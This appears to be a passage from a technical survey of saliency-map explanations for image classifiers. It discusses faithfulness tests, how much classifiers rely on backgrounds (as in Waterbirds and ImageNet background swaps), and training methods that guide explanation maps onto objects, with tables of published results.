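When a network learns from examples, researchers can confirm that it depends on a cue, but they can't be sure exactly which pixels it uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues describe a network that reached 100% accuracy on artificial pictures designed so that objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant. Their tests showed that it had learned to use only the objects at the edge. CLEVR-XAI, the set of computer-generated scenes that Arras and colleagues use, has the same problem, because a network can answer correctly without using the intended object in the intended way.

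Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that it detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one. Every pixel in a coloured patch contributes equally and the background contributes nothing, so the correct saliency map is known exactly. One of their measures is the share of a map's saliency that falls on the relevant pixels, which is the same formula as ObAlEx. Here the formula measures faithfulness, because the mask marks the pixels the network uses rather than those a person thinks it should use.

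They combined this share with a measure of how fully the map covers the relevant pixels, and required a combined score of at least 0.5. Grad-CAM met this threshold for pixels that count in favour of the label, although the researchers smoothed the correct map to allow for Grad-CAM's blurriness. DeepSHAP, which passes differences in the output back through the network, found the relevant pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the label from those that counted against it.

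Other methods passed or failed depending on their settings. LIME failed with one way of cutting the picture into patches and passed with two others. Integrated gradients failed when its starting picture was black and passed when it matched the background, a very dark grey that is hard to tell from black. A photograph has no single correct background colour. Someone who gets a poorly aligned map from either method should try other settings before blaming the classifier.

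Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test doesn't prove a method is faithful elsewhere. Their network also suits methods that spread saliency evenly over whole patches. A network that recognized birds by their beaks might give quite different results.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check tests of faithfulness. Many researchers test faithfulness by deleting or restoring the most salient pixels and observing how the output changes, but the altered images may be unlike any the network was trained on. To imitate this problem, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the network that behaves unpredictably when an image contains an unfamiliar colour. They then ranked the explanation methods by how well each matched the correct map and compared this ranking with those from three common tests.

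| Test | Agreement, normal network | Agreement, unpredictable network |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring pixels | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deleting pixels | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Removing random sets of pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

An agreement of 1 would mean identical rankings. With the unpredictable network, the pixel-restoring test ranked the methods no better than chance. Real networks may not behave this way, but a poor score on such a test isn't conclusive evidence against a map.

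### New backgrounds for real photographs

Researchers can avoid blank or unfamiliar areas by replacing the background with a real one. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and fish. It then cut out the objects and pasted each onto a background from another picture in the same group, or from a picture in a random group. Cutting and pasting leaves flaws in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects what the background shows.

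Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the background came from a random group, and networks trained only on the nine groups lost 13 to 22. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified ordinary pictures correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find at least one background that made a network answer with the background's group.

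The networks trained on the nine groups needed the background to classify an estimated 35% of the pictures correctly. This estimate may be too high because it includes every picture that a network classified correctly with its original background but incorrectly with a random one. A misleading new background may have caused some of those errors, even if the network didn't need the original background.

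More accurate networks tended to handle new backgrounds better. If alignment scores reflected how much networks depend on the background, more accurate networks should also tend to score higher, but Bang and colleagues found many exceptions. This evidence is only suggestive because the two studies tested different networks. A direct test would use one explanation method and measure both alignment and the accuracy lost when backgrounds are swapped, for the same networks.

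Xiao and colleagues came close to such a test. They trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate than an ordinary network on such pictures, but somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its saliency maps highlighted more of the object, as the claim about sound evidence predicts, but the researchers show maps for only two pictures and report no alignment score.

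A newer benchmark, *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026), varies how unsuitable the background is for the object. It places cut-out objects on 1,137 backgrounds with the original object removed, and ranks the pairings by how differently ten ImageNet classifiers represent the object's class and the background's original class. All 35 models tested became less accurate as the mismatch grew, and accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, followed the same pattern.

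Natural scenes caused most of the decline, while accuracy rose as the mismatch grew for some backgrounds showing human surroundings. The models that Bersch and colleagues name, such as ResNet-50, ViT and CLIP, are several years old, so the results may not hold for the newest systems.

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and combines information from them into a single summary, which it uses to choose the label. The researchers found that in some of ViT-B/16's errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the summary didn't. Giving the patches more weight in the answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the adjustment. So a network can contain good evidence from the object without using it properly. An explanation method that picked up the evidence in the patches could highlight the object even when the final answer was based on the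 background, although the researchers didn't test any saliency maps for this.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

In the experiments with planted cues, a change in accuracy showed what the network used. For ordinary classifiers, researchers usually rely on numerical tests of faithfulness, which can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

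*Sufficiency* is how far the label's probability falls when only the highlighted region remains, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is how far it falls when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better. *Infidelity* is how badly the values in a map predict the change in the output when the picture is altered.

Suppose a photograph shows a train, rails and a platform, and a classifier gives "train" these probabilities:

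| What is visible | Probability of "train" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.9 |
| Only the train | 0.5 |
| Everything except the train | 0.8 |
| Only the rails | 0.3 |
| Everything except the rails | 0.6 |

A map of the train has a sufficiency of 0.4 and a map of the rails 0.6, so the train map is more faithful by this criterion. But hiding the train lowers the probability by only 0.1, while hiding the rails lowers it by 0.3, so the rail map has better comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the train supports the label better by itself but the classifier relies more on the rails when the rest of the image is visible.

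A claim that object-aligned maps are or aren't faithful therefore means little unless it states the criterion used. In the brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues, for instance, the tests that restore pixels and those that delete them gave conflicting results, and one could report either result as the verdict.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these criteria measure different things, and that people should choose among them based on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice an American lender must send when it refuses someone credit. According to the *AttributionLab* results, a test can also fail to measure what it is supposed to, so choosing a suitable criterion is necessary but not enough.

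People often want an image classifier explained so they can find out whether it will still work in new surroundings. Of the faithfulness criteria, sufficiency comes closest to testing this, but it uses a picture of the train alone on a blank background, a kind of picture the classifier may never have seen in training. Putting the train in front of other plausible backgrounds would be a more direct test. If the classifier then stopped recognizing the train, a well-aligned map would be no reason to trust the classifier, whichever faithfulness criterion the map had satisfied.

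## Training classifiers to keep their explanations on the object

If well-aligned maps are a sign that a classifier relies on sound evidence, then training it until its maps lie on the object should make it more reliable when the background changes. *Model guidance* does this by penalizing saliency outside a region chosen by people, usually the object's box or mask.

### What the penalty does

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced the idea in a paper that shares its main title, *Right for the Right Reasons*, with the paper that proposed ObAlEx. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a classification loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability. Guidance reduces a sum instead:

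total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

Ross and colleagues' version of the penalty sums the squared input gradients at every pixel outside the region. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and a λ of 0 gives ordinary training.

A hypothetical classifier illustrates the effect on one training picture, which shows a waterbird on water. The classifier tells waterbirds from landbirds by adding up weighted evidence from the bird and the background. A waterbird's body counts as +1, water as +1 and land as −1. The weights start at 1 for the bird and 2 for the background.

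In a simple sum like this, the gradient for each kind of evidence is its weight, so two thirds of the saliency lies on the background. With λ at 0.5, the penalty adds 0.5 × 2² = 2 to the loss. The classification loss is only 0.05 because the classifier already gives "waterbird" a probability of 95%. In one training step of moderate size, the penalty lowers the background weight by 1, while the classification loss raises both weights by 0.02.

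| | Bird weight | Background weight | Saliency on bird | "Waterbird", on water | "Waterbird", on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 2.00 | 33% | 95% | 27% |
| After one step | 1.02 | 1.02 | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| After two steps | 1.08 | 0.57 | 66% | 84% | 63% |

After two steps, the classifier correctly identifies a waterbird on land, although the training picture showed one on water. It also becomes less confident about the training picture. This works because the saliency of the background is the same as the classifier's dependence on it, though the two can differ in a deep network.

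### Why one penalty fills the box

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four penalties, using bounding boxes because they are easier to draw than masks. The L1 penalty is the average difference between the map and the box, with the box set to 1 inside and 0 outside. PPCE (per-pixel cross-entropy) depends only on saliency inside the box and rises when it is low. RRR\* extends the penalty by Ross and colleagues to other explanation methods and depends only on saliency outside the box. The Energy penalty is the negative of the EPG score.

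Suppose a picture has 100 cells and the box covers 10 of them. The table gives the four penalties for three maps. Lower is better, but the columns have different scales.

| Map | L1 | PPCE | RRR\* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on two cells in the box, 0.1 on the other eight | 0.07 | 1.84 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 on all ten cells in the box | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 on all ten cells in the box and ten outside | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | −0.5 |

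If the two bright cells in the first map are a bird's beak, L1 penalizes the network for relying on the beak more than on the rest of the box. The L1 penalty is lowest when the map fills the box, including any grass in the corners. The Energy penalty is the same whether the map highlights only the beak or the full box, so the network can rely on any part of the object.

Rao and colleagues confirmed this with object masks for some of the test pictures. Within the boxes, networks trained with Energy had more of their saliency on the object than networks trained with L1. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% barely affected the Energy results but made the L1 results much worse.

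Energy is a ratio, so it can improve without any drop in the background's saliency. If the object and the background each have 9 units of saliency, the EPG score is 0.5. Tripling the object's saliency raises the score to 0.75. The object would then outweigh the background when the two conflict, but changing the background would alter the classifier's output as much as before.

### Guidance on everyday photographs

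Rao and colleagues tested the penalties on VOC and COCO, whose photographs often have several correct labels. They measured classification performance with the F1 score, which falls when a network misses labels or adds wrong ones. They mostly used versions of ResNet-50, and guided explanations that included Grad-CAM and B-cos maps. A B-cos network computes each output as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image, so its maps show exactly how much each pixel contributed to the output.

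The Energy loss gave the best combinations of EPG and F1 on both datasets, and the L1 loss generally gave the best combinations of IoU and F1. This is partly because Energy trains directly for the EPG score, while L1 rewards maps that match the whole box. With pixel-level guidance, a B-cos network reached an EPG of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%. The best EPG for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 of 69.0%.

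Overall, F1 fell somewhat as alignment improved, though there were exceptions, such as a ResNet-50 variant that gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 of F1. Rao and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the similarity of the training and test photographs. Context that helped in training still helps in the test, so a network that stops using it loses useful evidence.

Guidance needed very few boxes. With boxes for 1% of the VOC training pictures (25 pictures), EPG rose by up to 23.0 points and F1 fell by only 0.3. IoU was harder to improve, gaining 1.4 points while F1 fell by 2.5. Boxes for 10% of the pictures gave nearly the same results as boxes for all of them.

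Needing only 25 pictures is encouraging for anyone who has to pay for the bounding boxes, but it is a little suspicious that so few could change the explanation maps so much with so little effect on the predicted labels. Perhaps the networks already had good evidence from the objects and could easily stop using the background. Or perhaps the maps changed more than the evidence the networks use. Tests on ordinary photographs can't distinguish these possibilities, because the usual background is still there.

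### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds-100 is a better test because its training pictures show every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, while its test pictures also include the opposite pairings. Rao and colleagues used bounding boxes on 1% of the training pictures to guide networks towards the bird. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that the networks classified correctly, averaged over four runs with guidance and two without.

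| Network and guidance | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 43.4 | 37.2 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, L1 on pixels | 51.1 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
| B-cos, Energy on pixels | 56.1 | 40.4 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-50, none | 53.7 | 39.6 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-50, L1 on last layer | 55.4 | 57.1 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-50, Energy on last layer | 60.7 | 56.1 | 78.1 |

In their main results, Rao and colleagues describe waterbirds on land as the worst group, but the unguided networks did even worse on landbirds on water. The B-cos network guided with Energy still got about 60% of those landbirds wrong. Applying Energy to the pixels of the ordinary ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 53.7% to 47.9%.

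They also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background and guiding them towards everything outside the box. Bird and background always match in training, so both tasks use the same pictures and effectively the same labels, and only the guided region differs. When guided towards the bird with Energy, the B-cos network classified 56.1% of waterbirds on land as waterbirds. When guided towards the background, it classified 62.8% of the same pictures as land and the other 37.2% as water.

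Choosing a different region for the maps therefore changed what the network did when the bird and background didn't match. This is good evidence that guidance can change what a classifier relies on, and that the maps had some connection with what it relied on. It doesn't show that a high alignment score guarantees that a classifier isn't using the background. Rao and colleagues show example maps for the birds, including some errors in which a guided network still focused on the wrong region, but they don't give alignment scores to compare with the remaining errors.

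### Better maps with better robustness

In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) guided the saliency maps of ImageNet classifiers by briefly retraining seven vision transformers on 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 classes. One part of their loss pushes saliency on the background towards 0, and another pushes saliency on the object towards 1. A third rewards confidence in the network's own top prediction, to keep its accuracy from collapsing while its maps change.

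Accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. But it rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that tend to fool classifiers, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, whose photographers controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint. On these harder pictures, accuracy improved about as much for classes left out of the retraining as for those included. Accuracy on sketches, which often have no background to ignore, rose by only 0.9 points.

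The maps also improved. For one transformer, ViT-B, their average IoU with the segmented regions in ImageNet pictures rose from 58.3% to 65.8%. Chefer and colleagues give examples of corrected errors that fit the intended explanation, such as a lemon on grass that the original network had classified as a golf ball.

They then removed each part of the loss in turn. The table gives the accuracy of two of the networks in per cent.

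| Version | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet-A | ViT-B, ObjectNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A | DeiT-B, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 | 80.8 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| All three parts | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 | 80.5 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| Without background penalty | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 81.0 | 13.2 | 33.0 |
| Without object reward | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 80.3 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
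| Without confidence reward | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 81.0 | 15.5 | 36.1 |

The background penalty clearly matters, especially for DeiT-B. Rewarding saliency across the whole object made almost no difference on these two harder sets. Chefer and colleagues had given this reward little weight so that the network could still focus on specific features.

Moving saliency off the background explains only some of the improvement. ViT-B kept about two thirds of its gain on ObjectNet without the background penalty, and lost most of its gain on ImageNet-A without the confidence reward. Because the experiment removes one part at a time, it doesn't show how much the confidence reward would achieve alone.

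The networks whose maps improved most didn't always gain the most accuracy. AR-L, one of the two largest networks, gained 17.4 points of IoU and 5.1 points of accuracy on ObjectNet, while the smaller ViT-B gained 7.5 points of IoU and 7.1 of accuracy. Across all seven networks, the published figures give a correlation between IoU gain and accuracy gain of about 0.25 for ObjectNet and 0.6 for ImageNet-A. Seven networks are too few to estimate either correlation reliably, but the average improvement alone doesn't establish that better maps caused better accuracy.

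### Better generalization without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, initially expected saliency maps and accuracy to improve together. In their first task, which was artificial, networks had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. Each picture also had a small box in one of two corners, and its position indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in testing. An ordinary network relied on the box and failed completely. Guided networks did better, and those with better-placed maps tended to be more accurate.

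The researchers then used chest X-rays for two tasks. The first was to recognize an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source of X-rays, while in testing, 90% came from another. The mask was a large circle that left out the edges of the picture. The second task was to recognize pneumonia, with a similar reversal in the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The masks for this task came from boxes that mark the signs of disease.

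They tested several ways of using the masks. GradMask penalizes gradients outside the mask, much as RRR does. ActDiff penalizes the difference between the network's internal features for the full picture and those for a copy with its background pixels shuffled, and puts no penalty on the map itself. An adversarial method is meant to make the same two sets of features similar, using a second network trained to distinguish them. The simplest approach is to train only on pictures with shuffled backgrounds.

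The table shows the results on the reversed test pictures, averaged over ten runs. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. IoU measures how much the gradient maps overlap the masks.

| Training | Heart AUC | Heart IoU | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
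| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Networks trained on shuffled backgrounds had the best average AUC for hearts, although their maps were no better placed than those of ordinary networks. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but slightly lowered IoU. Someone choosing among these networks by alignment would have picked GradMask for pneumonia, although it did no better than guessing.

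GradMask did a little better than that comparison suggests. An AUC of 0.20 means that the ordinary network was following the misleading cue. GradMask raised the AUC to 0.49, so it may have reduced the network's reliance on the cue without teaching it to recognize pneumonia. The differences for hearts are also small compared with the variation between runs.

Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between alignment and generalization in the X-rays. They caution that they used small datasets and large, artificial shifts. Their results are strong evidence against using alignment alone to choose a network, but they don't show that guidance never works, since GradMask improved both alignment and generalization in the heart images.

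### How both results can hold

Chefer and colleagues mainly compare the same networks before and after guidance, whereas Viviano and colleagues also test whether networks with better-placed maps generalize better across different training methods. Guidance could improve maps and accuracy on average even if an individual network's map were a poor predictor of how well that network generalizes.

A background penalty can discourage a network from using the grass around a lemon, because the grass is outside the lemon. But differences between X-ray machines or viewing directions can affect the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network could rely on them while its maps stay inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues note that none of their methods is guaranteed to remove a misleading cue within the mask.

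Guidance can also change the map more than it changes the evidence the network uses. Suppose water adds 2 points to the "waterbird" score once enough of it is visible, and more water adds nothing. In a picture with plenty of water, a slight change to the water doesn't affect the score, so the gradient there and the penalty are both 0. Removing all the water would still lower the score by 2 points. Training could therefore push the network towards this arrangement instead of removing its reliance on water.

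The pneumonia results hint at this. GradMask penalizes gradients, and the IoU of its gradient maps rose from 0.10 to 0.17, while the IoU of maps made by covering parts of the image stayed at 0.08. For hearts, both kinds of map improved, but the gradient maps improved more (0.40 to 0.57, against 0.41 to 0.50). These are averages of results that vary a good deal, and the two kinds of map measure different things even in an unguided network. Still, researchers who guide one kind of map should check the result with a kind they didn't train.

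A cell in the last layer of a convolutional network can draw on an area of the image much larger than the patch beneath it, so a cell over the bird can contain information about the water. If training guides a late layer, a Grad-CAM map that highlights this cell would look perfectly aligned even if the classifier were using the water. Rao and colleagues got their best Waterbirds results by guiding the last layer, so this didn't stop the method from working there, but the map alone couldn't have ruled out the problem.

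Making a network rely less on the background may or may not show up in its explanation maps. In the task with crosses, networks trained on shuffled backgrounds generalized well, although their maps still highlighted the misleading box. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds to test ObAlEx, the network's alignment score rose.

### Human-marked parts as the target

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* used ClickMe maps as the target instead of object masks. Its training routine, the *neural harmonizer*, rewards networks for matching these maps as well as for predicting the correct labels. Harmonized networks became more accurate and more similar to people, whereas among ordinary networks the more accurate ones tend to resemble people less.

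Retraining with object masks, as Chefer and colleagues did, slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Human-marked parts may well be a better target, since they leave the network free to ignore uninformative parts of the object. But the two projects also differ in their networks, their training and the amount of human data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the target. A fair test would be to train the same network once with each kind of target, on the same pictures, and compare the results on new backgrounds.

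Similarity to people and robustness are different properties. The harmonizer trains networks to be more similar to people, so their gain in accuracy is more surprising than their gain in similarity, and it could have several causes. Fel distinguishes *where* the important features are from *how* a person or network combines them into a decision. A map guides where a network looks more directly than how it uses what is there. For example, a network that has learned to look at a bird's beak could still rely on the beak's colour when people rely on its shape.

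### When the map produces the prediction

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) presents PiNets, networks that compute their predictions from the explanation map, which might seem to close the gap between maps and evidence. In the paper, "aligned" means that the explanation directly produces the prediction, regardless of whether it lies on the object.

A PiNet first turns the picture into a map with one value per pixel. It then multiplies each value by the brightness of the pixel and adds up the products. With a fixed constant and scale, the sum is the score:

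score = constant + scale × sum of (map value × pixel brightness)

Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect triangles in artificial pictures of triangles, squares and circles. One version had an unsuitable decoder, the part of the network that draws the explanation map. It classified the pictures accurately, but its maps looked random. Although the network used these maps to produce its answers, people could learn almost nothing from them. So an explanation can be part of the calculation without lying on the object or making sense to a person.

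With a suitable decoder, the maps picked out the triangles without any training on their locations. With the best threshold for each method, ordinary PiNets did slightly worse than Grad-CAM at separating triangles from everything else. Adding 25 correct maps to the training data, alongside 800 labelled pictures, made the thresholded maps nearly perfect. The result with 25 boxes on VOC was similar, but here changing the map necessarily changes the calculation that gives the answer.

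Training a classifier to keep its explanations on the object still doesn't guarantee that its answer is independent of the background. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a cat beside a litter box. The map may highlight only the cat, but the network computes the map from the whole picture and may highlight the cat partly because it has detected the litter box. The class score is a sum over the cat's pixels, but the values of those pixels in the map depend on the box. The alignment score would be perfect, yet the network might fail to find a cat on a sofa.

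They tested for this indirectly by multiplying each picture by its map, which hides most of what the map leaves out, and classifying the result. Accuracy often fell, by amounts that varied considerably between networks, and it fell least when they averaged ten PiNets. Any drop could be partly because the altered pictures look unfamiliar, and they leave a thorough test of context to future work.
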